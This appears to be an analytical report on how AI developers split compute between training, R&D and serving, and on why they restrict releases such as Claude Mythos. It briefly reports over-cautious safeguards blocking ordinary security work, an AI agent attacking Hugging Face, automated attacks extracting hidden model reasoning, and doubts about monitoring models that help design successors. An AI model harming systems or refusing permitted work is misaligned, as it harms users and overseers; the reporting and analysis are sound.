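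Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act does not make clear whether a distilled model's total compute should include the compute used for the model it learned from, if that earlier model was below the Act's threshold. They recommend that regulators assume in such cases that distillation reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

Ord wants regulators to keep thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He also suggests testing models with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

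## How companies divide compute between training and serving

One replica of the invented model needs a thousandth of the accelerators in its training cluster, but a popular service runs many replicas. Theory suggests that a company as a whole should use similar amounts of compute for training and serving. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly consistent with this, although the comparison depends on what counts as training.

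### Why the two might be similar

Epoch AI has argued for dividing compute equally between training and serving, because a developer can use more of one to reduce the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If ten times the training compute produces a model that does the same work with a tenth of the serving compute, the developer can use 10 units for each, and the total falls from 101 units to 20. A developer that starts with 100 units for training and 1 for serving can save just as much by cutting training compute to a tenth and using ten times as much for serving.

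The exchange may not be one for one. Suppose that increasing training compute by β orders of magnitude reduces inference compute by α orders. The total after a shift of size t is:

> total compute = training × 10^(βt) + inference × 10^(−αt)

Total compute is lowest when a very small shift between training and inference, in either direction, saves nothing. This happens when β × training compute equals α × inference compute, so training's share of the total is α ÷ (α + β).

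In one of Epoch AI's examples, using ten times as much compute for training reduces the inference compute needed for the same quality a hundredfold. A developer with 300 units of compute would then get the best quality by using 200 for training and 100 for serving. A developer that used 150 for each could get the same quality with 283 units in total by using 26% more for training and 37% less for serving.

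Training or serving would take ten times as much compute as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates are far from either ratio. They imply that training takes 37% of compute when developers train smaller models on more text, and 67% when models make repeated attempts and checking the answers takes little compute.

The formula assumes that the developer can keep spending more compute on training to reduce the compute needed for inference. A developer that has already used every known way to do this can only buy more accelerators as demand grows, and serving may then take most of its compute. The formula also assumes that the developer knows its future demand and that compute costs the same whenever and however it is used. Epoch AI accepts that these assumptions are false but still expects training and serving compute to stay within a factor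 of ten of each other.

The formula also leaves out compute that doesn't go into the model users receive. Failed experiments and models that are never released can use far more compute than the final training run.

### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from documents that the company had shown investors that September. Journalists reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI guessed that the real amount for 2024 was $2 billion. On that basis, training and research together took $5 billion, and serving took 26% of the total. Without the adjustment, serving's share would be 31%.

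These figures rely on projections for the last quarter of 2024. They also appear to omit Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so they understate the compute used to serve those models worldwide.

Only about $500 million of the R&D money paid for final training runs, the ones that produced released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of R&D FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

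OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on R&D as on serving, but more than three times as much on serving as on final training runs. Whether training or serving appears larger in these accounts depends on whether training includes all R&D or only the final runs. Both ratios are well within Epoch AI's factor of ten.

Anthropic's figures are more recent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how the company divided its compute, based on the prospectus Anthropic filed for a share sale in October 2026. The table compares those estimates with Epoch AI's for OpenAI.

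| Compute spending | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total | $6.8 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.8 billion (26%), including free users | At most $1.02 billion (44%) | At most $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Serving free users | Included above | At most $0.12 billion (5%) | At most $0.64 billion (7%) |
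| R&D, including internal use | $5 billion (74%) | At least $1.20 billion (51%) | At least $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Final training runs, within R&D | About $0.5 billion (7%) | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers more than doubled in a year, but its R&D spending grew about fivefold. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI had earlier used reporting by The Information to estimate $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. That puts serving at 40% of the total, between the shares for the two halves in the table. The total of $6.8 billion is slightly less than the $7.33 billion in the prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

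Serving's share of compute fell even though demand was strong. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, and the company told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. With more accelerators, it might have used a larger share of them for serving.

Anthropic spent another $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026). About $5 billion of that went to short-term capacity, according to the amended prospectus (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic buys this capacity at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts provide. Serving's share may therefore have risen again after June.

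OpenAI's balance may have moved towards serving. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. It also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a total of about $17 billion for 2025. If both figures are right, R&D's share fell from about three-quarters to a little over half. The figures come from separate analyses, and one is a projection, so the change could be smaller.

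Fast growth also makes R&D look large relative to serving in any single year, because a company develops models now for the customers it expects later. Anthropic spent $1.2 billion on R&D in the first half of 2025. A year later, when some of that work had presumably gone into the models on sale, it spent up to $3 billion on serving in six months. The parity argument is about a model's whole lifetime, over which serving may well cost more relative to R&D than appears from the annual accounts.

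The accounts therefore support Epoch AI's conclusion that neither training nor serving takes far more compute than the other. They are weak evidence for its reasoning, because companies short of accelerators could arrive at similar proportions without trying to minimise total compute.

### Serving inside the R&D budget

Much of what companies count as R&D is running models. Most of the GPUs in Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, for example, were generating rollouts. Developers also run models to write synthetic training text, and Anthropic's R&D figure includes its staff's use of Claude.

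Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses hardware less efficiently than pre-training. In their main text they put its utilisation at 5–20%, compared with 15–35% for pre-training, but in their appendix they give 1–10%. A company that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning could report the same R&D share while using many more of its accelerators to run models.

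AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts how a leading company would divide its compute in 2027, in a scenario where AI systems take over much of AI research. Experiments get 35%, synthetic data 20%, and the AI systems that do the research 5–10%. Training runs and serving customers appear to get about 20% each. Customers would thus receive about a fifth of the compute, but running models to serve them, generate synthetic data and do research would take 45–50% in total, even before counting the rollouts in experiments and training runs. The forecast is built around an unusual scenario, and no company has published such a detailed division.

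Companies can also move the same accelerator between training and serving. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool and assigns it to wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). An accelerator that generates rollouts is already running a copy of a model, so an operator can switch it to serving customers fairly easily. DeepSeek does the reverse at night, when it moves serving machines to research and training.

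### From dollars to accelerators

Rental prices can be used to roughly convert these accounts into a cluster-to-fleet ratio. At $2 per H100-hour, the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2024 would have rented about 100,000 H100s for the year. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest training run of the period, had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, so the ratio is between 0.4 and 1.

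Epoch AI allows for prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Across that range, the fleet would have 68,000 to 137,000 H100s, and the ratio could be from 0.3 to 1.5. Including Microsoft's own serving would lower the ratio. DeepSeek's ratio, calculated from machine counts instead of prices, was also about 1.

Final training runs took only 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, even though the cluster for one of them may have been as large as the serving fleet. The share could be this small because the run lasted three to five and a half months and the cluster probably cost less than the highest estimate. The same accelerators were available for experiments and other work for the rest of the year.

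Anthropic has not said how many accelerators it uses for a training run. By the same conversion, the amount it spent on serving in the first half of 2026 would have been enough to rent about 270,000 H100s, or about 350,000 if the cost of serving free users is included. GPT-6 Astra's training cluster of at least 100,000 GPUs had about the same peak speed as 250,000 H100s, if the GPUs were GB200s. If Anthropic trained on a cluster that size, it would be somewhat smaller than the company's serving fleet. The estimate of the serving fleet could easily be wrong by half, because Anthropic rents several kinds of chips under contracts of many lengths.

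A third comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate, based on the total power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, that the company had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI used 26% of that for serving, the same share as in its 2024 spending, its serving fleet would equal 440,000 H100s. If it used nearly half, as the figures for 2025 suggest, the fleet would equal about 800,000. Astra's cluster would be smaller than either fleet, unless it was much larger than the published minimum.

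These companies therefore serve their models with about as many accelerators as their largest training cluster contains, and often more.

### How much demand fills a training cluster

The invented model's 1,000 replicas use as many accelerators as its training cluster and generate about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. The developer needs more accelerators for serving than for training once demand exceeds that volume.

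Sam Altman claimed in early 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI. The invented model could generate that many tokens a day with 46 replicas, which would use less than 5% of its cluster. On the one day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek reported figures, its users received 168 billion tokens, which would take 76 replicas.

Demand has grown substantially since then. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. That figure includes both input and output. If the proportions matched DeepSeek's, about 1.9 trillion of those tokens would be output, close to the break-even volume. Processing the 6.7 trillion input tokens would require more accelerators, as would ChatGPT's traffic, which the API figure excludes.

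Anthropic's spending leads to a similar conclusion. If Anthropic had spent its serving budget for early 2026 on renting H100s to run the hypothetical model, they would have generated between 6 and 7.5 trillion tokens a day, about three times the break-even volume.

Companies serve a mixture of models, many of which are smaller than the hypothetical one and need less compute to run, so a company can process several trillion tokens a day with a smaller fleet than these figures imply. The original intuition holds for a developer with few customers, which would have most of its training cluster free once training ended. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have too many customers for this to apply to them.

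### How many copies a training cluster could run

Estimates of how many copies of a model could run after training range from thousands to hundreds of millions. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of "copy".

With about 1,100 requests in progress on each replica, the invented model's cluster could handle 1.1 million requests at once. If each request counts as a copy of the model, that roughly fits Dario Amodei's 2024 estimate of "millions" of copies. In the same essay, he imagines each copy working independently at 10 to 100 times human speed. The invented model writes about 17 words a second for each request, which is faster than any typist, but whether one copy could do a person's job depends on the model's ability as well as its speed.

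Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, arrived at a much larger number in 2022. He wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His copy is a worker employed for a year, and his budget is all the compute that the training run consumed, however many chips supplied it:

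> copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

If a training run takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the formula gives about 300 million copies. It gives about 430,000 for the invented model, because that model's training run is more than 8,000 times smaller, though each stream needs only about a tenth as much compute. Karnofsky's number therefore depends on a training run far larger than any that companies have disclosed. It also doesn't mean the training cluster could run all those copies at once.

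Jason Li estimates, in a report summarised on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that the memory in all AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models.

| Estimate | Compute available | Meaning of one copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Invented model | One training cluster | One request in progress | 1.1 million |
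| Invented model, with 100 attempts at each task | One training cluster | 100 requests working on one task | 11,000 |
| Amodei | The chips from one training run | One independent, fast worker | Millions |
| Karnofsky | All the compute consumed by one training run | One human-level worker for a year | Several hundred million |
| Epoch AI | AI chips shipped through 2027 | One frontier-model agent | 33–171 million |

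The second row applies Toby Ord's point about using a hundred times more inference for each task. If the extra inference goes to parallel attempts, 100 streams together make up one worker. If the model reasons for longer instead, the cluster still runs about 1.1 million streams, but each takes a hundred times as long to finish a task.

All the estimates for a single cluster assume that the developer uses the whole cluster to serve the finished model. A company that did so would have to stop its experiments or find other accelerators for them. Anthropic evidently chose not to give up that much research, since it used about two-thirds of its compute for R&D and internal work while customers were asking for more.

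## The argument from the compute gap to a two-tier market

A developer that has just trained its strongest model has to decide who may use it. The gap between training and serving seems to favour a two-tier market, in which some users have a markedly stronger model than the public can buy. The argument has five steps:

1. Training is a sunk cost. The developer has already spent the money, whoever uses the model.
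2. A few replicas are enough for the developer's staff or for selected customers.
3. Serving everyone who wants the model takes a large fleet.
4. Accelerators are scarce, so the developer can't spare that many for its strongest model.
5. The strongest model therefore goes to a few users, and the public gets one that is cheaper to run.

The claims about sunk costs, replicas and fleets are broadly correct, but they would also be true in a market where anyone can buy the strongest model. The argument for a two-tier market therefore also needs a shortage of accelerators or some other reason to withhold the model.

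### What a small replica makes cheap

Once a developer has paid to train a model, that cost is sunk and should not affect who gets the model. The developer does best by choosing whichever use will bring in the most from then on, which could be private use or sale to everyone. The accelerators, however, still have other uses. Each one that serves the public is unavailable for research or the next training run, so serving displaces other work even for a company that owns all its chips.

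Private use is cheap compared with training. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the invented model's 35-day training run would cost $168 million. Running one replica on 100 accelerators would cost $200 an hour, or about $1.75 million a year, which is roughly 1% of the training cost.

That holds even if the developer's staff use the model heavily. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes a 36-hour research run at a frontier developer that used 31 million tokens. If all of those were output tokens, one replica of the invented model could support about 100 such runs at once. A thousand researchers who each kept one run going day and night would need ten replicas, or 1% of the training cluster.

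Selling the model to many users costs far more in total but less per token, because their requests fill the batches. The table applies the earlier estimates of the replica's speed to three groups of users.

| Users of the invented model | Requests in progress | Accelerators | Rental cost per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A small approved group | 20 | 100 | $200 | About $110 |
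| Enough users to fill one replica | 1,100 | 100 | $200 | $2.20 |
| The public | 1.1 million | 100,000 | $200,000 | $2.20 |

Dwarkesh Patel's *What I learned this week* gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as $25 per million tokens. The $2.20 figure is for the invented model, not Opus, and it leaves out the cost of reading prompts and every expense besides chips. Even so, a developer with costs anywhere near these could sell its model to the public at a profit if it could get the accelerators.

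The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to serve. A model five times as large has the same cluster-to-replica ratio, but each of its tokens costs about five times as much. A high cost per token might keep a model from the public, as Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

### Scarce accelerators

AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in detail in *Cut Off* that capacity will limit access. He contrasts AI with ordinary software, which companies like Microsoft can supply to another customer at little extra cost. An AI company with no spare accelerators can take on a new customer only by giving someone else less.

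Leicht calls the compute needed for another thousand tokens high. That is hard to defend as a claim about rental cost, because a thousand tokens from the invented model cost about a fifth of a cent. It makes more sense as a claim about what the same accelerators could have done for somebody else, since a company as short of compute as Anthropic gives up other uses of its accelerators to serve those tokens.

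He doesn't expect efficiency gains to solve the problem. They may make today's best model cheap within a year, but the best model by then will probably need more compute. This matters to people who need the best model available, such as a security team whose attackers might have it, but less to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet and can wait for prices to fall.

In a shortage, though, a company has a reason to raise its price before it has a reason to choose its customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators for serving. They can generate about 2.2 trillion tokens a day from the invented model, or about 440 billion from a model five times as large. The larger model brings in more revenue per accelerator if customers will pay more than five times as much per token for it. Some will, and the rest will buy the smaller model. This looks like a two-tier market, but any customer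 who pays the higher price can use the larger model.

OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4.5. It initially sold the model to the public at a very high price rather than limiting sales to selected customers. The high cost per token made the model harder to keep on the market, and OpenAI later withdrew it.

The cheaper model for everyone else is easy to make. Anthropic has written, in a post quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers. Many customers may also prefer the cheaper model. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) puts frontier models' share of tokens at 53% in August 2026 and in the mid-40s by early October. These figures suggest that part of the public uses weaker models by choice, though they deserve some caution because Tunguz is a venture investor arguing that models have become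 a commodity.

The most direct evidence that serving costs can delay a release comes from Anthropic drafts that leaked in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they described Mythos, a new model that Anthropic later restricted to selected partners, as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. But the drafts also gave the danger of cyberattacks as a reason to go slowly, and Anthropic said they were only early versions of posts it was considering.

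R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of compute probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. In the weeks before, OpenAI had closed its video service Sora, which was reportedly costing about $1 million a day, and said it needed the GPUs for other work. Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and claude.ai had 98.73% uptime over 90 days, or about 27 hours offline.

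All of this is good evidence of a shortage, but much weaker evidence that the shortage determined who got Mythos. The selected partners also received $100 million in usage credits, whereas a company whose only problem was capacity would more likely have charged them a high price. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises the possibility that talk of danger was a cover for a lack of compute, but only as a question.

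### Reasons to keep a model back

A developer with plenty of accelerators might still withhold its best model. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, thinks the decision depends on how far ahead the developer is. If it has a long lead, it can sell access at a high markup. If several developers are level, the profit comes from products built on the models. If its lead is narrow, as he said OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in July 2026, it may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that rivals can't match with older models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) raises the possibility that such developers will become something like holding companies for their own software businesses.

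How many replicas this plan needs depends on the product. If the strong model writes an accounting program that then runs on ordinary computers, a few replicas could support a business with millions of customers. But if the program calls the model whenever a customer asks a question, the developer needs many replicas, and its customers are using the strong model, though only for accounting. Claude Code, one of Kantrowitz's examples of developers moving into products, also calls the model while customers use it. The compute gap therefore helps his argument most for software that the model writes but that doesn't call the model when it runs.

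Patel expects research to be the main reason for holding models back. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model will burden developers more and benefit them less as AI takes over more of AI research. Before a release, a developer has to build safety filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and do legal and public-relations work. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model.

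Patel adds that powerful releases may become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and that companies may fear a government reaction. A developer that believes it can reach superintelligence first will also see little value in extra revenue from its current model. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, faster progress would widen the gap between the public and private models.

He is describing an incentive, and he opposes the outcome. The shift in Anthropic's compute spending towards R&D is consistent with his prediction, but the company's accounts don't show which models its researchers were using.

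More recent reporting gives safety as the reason for withholding models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and arguments over whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some people think that if the companies did so, outsiders might get access only through products for particular fields, much as Kantrowitz suggested.

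Safety is a more convincing reason not to run a model at all than to keep it for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Patel similarly argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping a member of the public do harm, it shouldn't trust the same monitoring when the model is helping to design its successor.

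Leicht's security argument is mainly about misuse. A developer may give defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model. He expects the US government to turn such voluntary limits into a rule, for reasons that may go beyond safety. Intelligence agencies might want to exploit the flaws before anyone repairs them, and an administration could use access to American models as leverage in trade talks. None of these motives depends on how much compute a model needs, and a dangerous model that ran on a laptop would be at least as worrying as one that needed 100 accelerators.

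Caution can also coincide with commercial interest. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that developers who call for a slower pace may be sincere, but would also benefit strategically from the extra time. An outsider who sees only the delay can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

### Protection against distillation

Another reason to withhold a model is that competitors can train on its outputs. Patel supposes that a trillion tokens might be enough to copy most of a frontier model's abilities, though he says he has no idea if that's right. At $25 per million, a trillion tokens would cost $25 million, about 15% of the rental cost of the invented model's training run. The invented model's cluster could generate that many in about 11 hours, so a copier's requests wouldn't stand out much in the traffic of a large service.

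Leicht thinks developers can't tolerate such quick copying for long, because they would have only about six months to recover their R&D costs before a copy appeared. Semafor points out that secrecy would prevent the copying and remove the security concerns.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models at the institute Ai2, is more sceptical. He wants American developers to be able to sell access without losing their intellectual property, but in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) he says they should enforce this themselves rather than ask the government for bans. He does support withholding a model if it has a truly dangerous ability, arguing that its developer shouldn't put it behind an interface that anyone can query.

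Lambert also doubts that distillation explains the success of Chinese models. In *Open models recap*, he says a rival's outputs are useful in early post-training, when a model learns from worked examples. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, and a big run may involve 20 to 40 million rollouts. Using a rival's best model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive.

According to Lambert, Thompson (2026) argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation instead becomes more valuable with reinforcement learning, because strong models can act as graders. Lambert's cost argument is persuasive if a rival's model grades every rollout, but a developer could have that model grade a small sample and train its own grader on the results. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, says it is an open question how much a stronger teacher helps, and he doubts that anyone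 will publish the answer.

Developers can also try to protect a model while continuing to sell it. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users because the reasoning is especially useful for training other models. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports that automated attacks extracted hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

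These are the company's own tests, and they cover only one way of copying a model. Patel notes that much of a coding model's value lies in how it edits files and runs commands. If that happens on the customer's computer, the developer can't hide it. Better protection therefore weakens the case for withholding a model but doesn't remove it.

### Reasons to sell

The gap between training and serving compute is itself a reason to sell widely. Toby Ord observes in his GovAI report that AI companies, like software companies, have had large upfront costs and low costs for each additional customer. Such a business has an incentive to set low prices and attract many customers. Industries like this also tend to have only a few companies, because a small company can't spread its upfront costs over as many customers.

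If the developer of the invented model runs one full replica for a year, the $168 million training bill adds about $210 per million tokens to the $2.20 cost of serving. If it runs 1,000 replicas, training adds only 21 cents. The real difference in cost per token could be larger, because a developer also has to recover the rest of its R&D spending.

The cost of training a finished model is sunk, so a developer can ignore it when deciding what to do with that model, but the developer still needs income or new investment to train the next one. Investors who expect the company to recover its costs will want to know how it can do that with a private model.

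A few selected customers would struggle to replace the revenue a developer gets from selling to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. To match that, fifty customers, roughly the number of partners that first had access to Mythos, would each have had to pay $340 million for the quarter. A developer would lose much less revenue if it restricted one model and continued to sell others. But developers can often charge the most for their strongest model, and Kantrowitz concedes that withholding it would probably "demolish" a developer's revenue from selling direct access.

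Competition adds to the pressure to sell. If two developers have equally good models and only one sells, customers go to the seller, and the other gives up the revenue without keeping an exclusive advantage. A developer that stays well ahead doesn't face this problem, so the pressure depends on how many companies are at the frontier.

Observers disagree about that number. Lambert wrote in March 2026 that two or perhaps three companies were becoming an oligopoly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model now takes, but described three as having little to show for it. By July, Kantrowitz expected five to seven. Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026) describes in *Patience on AI* as the company's first frontier model. The number of competitors tended to grow during 2026,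 which gives a company more to lose by withholding a model.

Open models add to the pressure on prices because buyers can always threaten to switch to them. Patience argues that open models set the price even without a large market share. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers, according to Tunguz.

Lower prices could eventually push developers the other way. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to drive the price of running models down towards the cost of producing tokens, leaving little lasting profit. They agree with Kantrowitz that developers will look for profit in products and close ties with business customers, but they expect this to lock customers in. Developers can do that while still selling the underlying model, and cheap access to it can bring customers to their products.

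When an interviewer asked Sam Altman about keeping the best models private, he said he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His statement isn't a binding commitment, and OpenAI has since restricted some cybersecurity abilities. But there is some reason to take it seriously, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in a large market.

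Ord's point about low marginal cost applies less if future models use more compute for each answer, because each customer would then cost more to serve and the business would be less like software.

### Three kinds of tier

Two users can have unequal access to AI even if they use the same underlying model. The table separates three ways a favoured group can have better access than the public.

| What differs | What the favoured group has | Accelerators saved by limiting it to that group |
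|---|---|---|
| Weights | A stronger model | Many, if the stronger model costs more per token |
| Safeguards | The same model with fewer refusals | Almost none |
| Amount of reasoning | The same model, working longer or making more attempts | Roughly in proportion to the tokens |

Most people who speak of a secret model mean one whose weights differ from the public model's. For instance, Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Claude that the company had not released. Because the cluster-to-replica ratio is high, a developer has enough compute to run such a model for its staff, but this doesn't explain why it would refuse to sell the model. It might refuse because the cost per token is high and accelerators are scarce, at least until more accelerators arrive or engineers make the model cheaper to run.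 If the stronger model costs no more per token than the public one, the developer has no compute-related reason to restrict it.

Differences in safeguards have little to do with compute, because a model takes about as many accelerators with safety filters as without them. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that Anthropic eventually "tacked some guardrails on" and sold a Mythos-class model to anyone who would pay. Its buyers are no worse off than the approved users for most tasks, but they can be much worse off for a few. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but the safeguards blocked them. According to Brand, they had to use GLM, a weaker Chinese model with fewer restrictions.

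Of the differences between the tiers, compute best explains the amount of reasoning. The relevant gap is between the compute needed for a short answer and a long one, and the size of the training cluster plays no part. At $2.20 per million tokens, a 500-token reply from the invented model costs about a tenth of a cent. With 500,000 tokens of reasoning, it costs about $1.10. A $20 subscription would cover the accelerator time for about 18,000 of the short replies or 18 of the long ones, so a company can't offer unlimited long reasoning at that price.

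Parekh compares the 31 million tokens used over 36 hours in his research example with the limit of about 3 million for the same period on a $200-a-month plan. At the highest public prices, the 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250. A member of the public could buy that much reasoning if the model were on sale and the developer did not cap use below that amount, so the inequality is mainly one of money. The developer's own staff have a further advantage because the company pays only what the tokens cost to produce, which would be about $70 for the hypothetical model.

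## Restricted releases in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to several of their strongest models. When they cited a shortage of accelerators, they rationed access by price or subscription plan, so anyone who paid enough could use the model. They chose users one by one only when they cited security or a request from the US government.

### GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it in ChatGPT. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025). He promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to the $20 Plus plan.

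OpenAI's chief executive plainly admitted a compute shortage, but its expected effect was small. Someone who wanted GPT-4.5 could pay ten times as much for a month or wait about a week.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and announced the same day that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was as good or better in key areas "at a much lower cost", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*.

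OpenAI told VentureBeat that individual ChatGPT users would keep GPT-4.5. Users on the company's developer forum later reported, in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, that it had also disappeared from ChatGPT after GPT-5 came out. One of them paraphrased the explanation from OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a need to get the GPUs back.

The compute and commercial reasons for this withdrawal are hard to separate. Once OpenAI had a much cheaper model of similar quality, it had little reason to keep using accelerators to serve a very large one. However, the withdrawal doesn't fit the two-tier argument well, because developers, who paid for every token, lost the model before ordinary subscribers did.

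### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

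Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding security flaws to its general ability to understand and change complex software. Anthropic restricted the model because of that skill, which also kept its other abilities from the public.

At the list price, the $100 million in credits buys at most 800 billion output tokens, which one replica of the invented model, with its 100 accelerators, could generate in a year. This is a rough estimate of the compute the programme needed, because Mythos may take far more compute per token, and partners who scan code would use many more tokens for input than for output. Even if the programme took ten times as much compute, it would occupy about 1,000 accelerators for a year, or 1% of a cluster of 100,000. Serving a few dozen organisations was therefore probably cheap for Anthropic, as assumed in the two-tier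 argument, but that doesn't explain why the company left everyone else out.

Anthropic said it restricted the release for security reasons. On 2 June it added about 150 partners, in over 15 countries, to the roughly 50 already in the programme. It chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed.

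A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards, which it had spent the preceding weeks testing with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. The safeguards must have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote that they did not exist. The order of events still fits the stated reason, since the public got access once Anthropic considered the safeguards ready.

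Cost could also explain these events. In leaked drafts, Anthropic planned to make Mythos more efficient before any general release. The public version came out in June at a price 60% below that of Mythos Preview two months earlier. One would expect such a cut if Anthropic had made the model more efficient, although the June model was a newer version and its price may not reflect the cost of serving it. Compute may therefore have contributed to the delay in April and May.

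### One model, sold as Fable and as Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the new model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

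The two products "share the same underlying model" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026) but have different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable and its responses. If they detect a possibly dangerous request, the software sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, so a programmer doing ordinary security work may get the weaker model. The classifiers also catch requests that look like distillation attempts, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Blocking those requests protects Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public.

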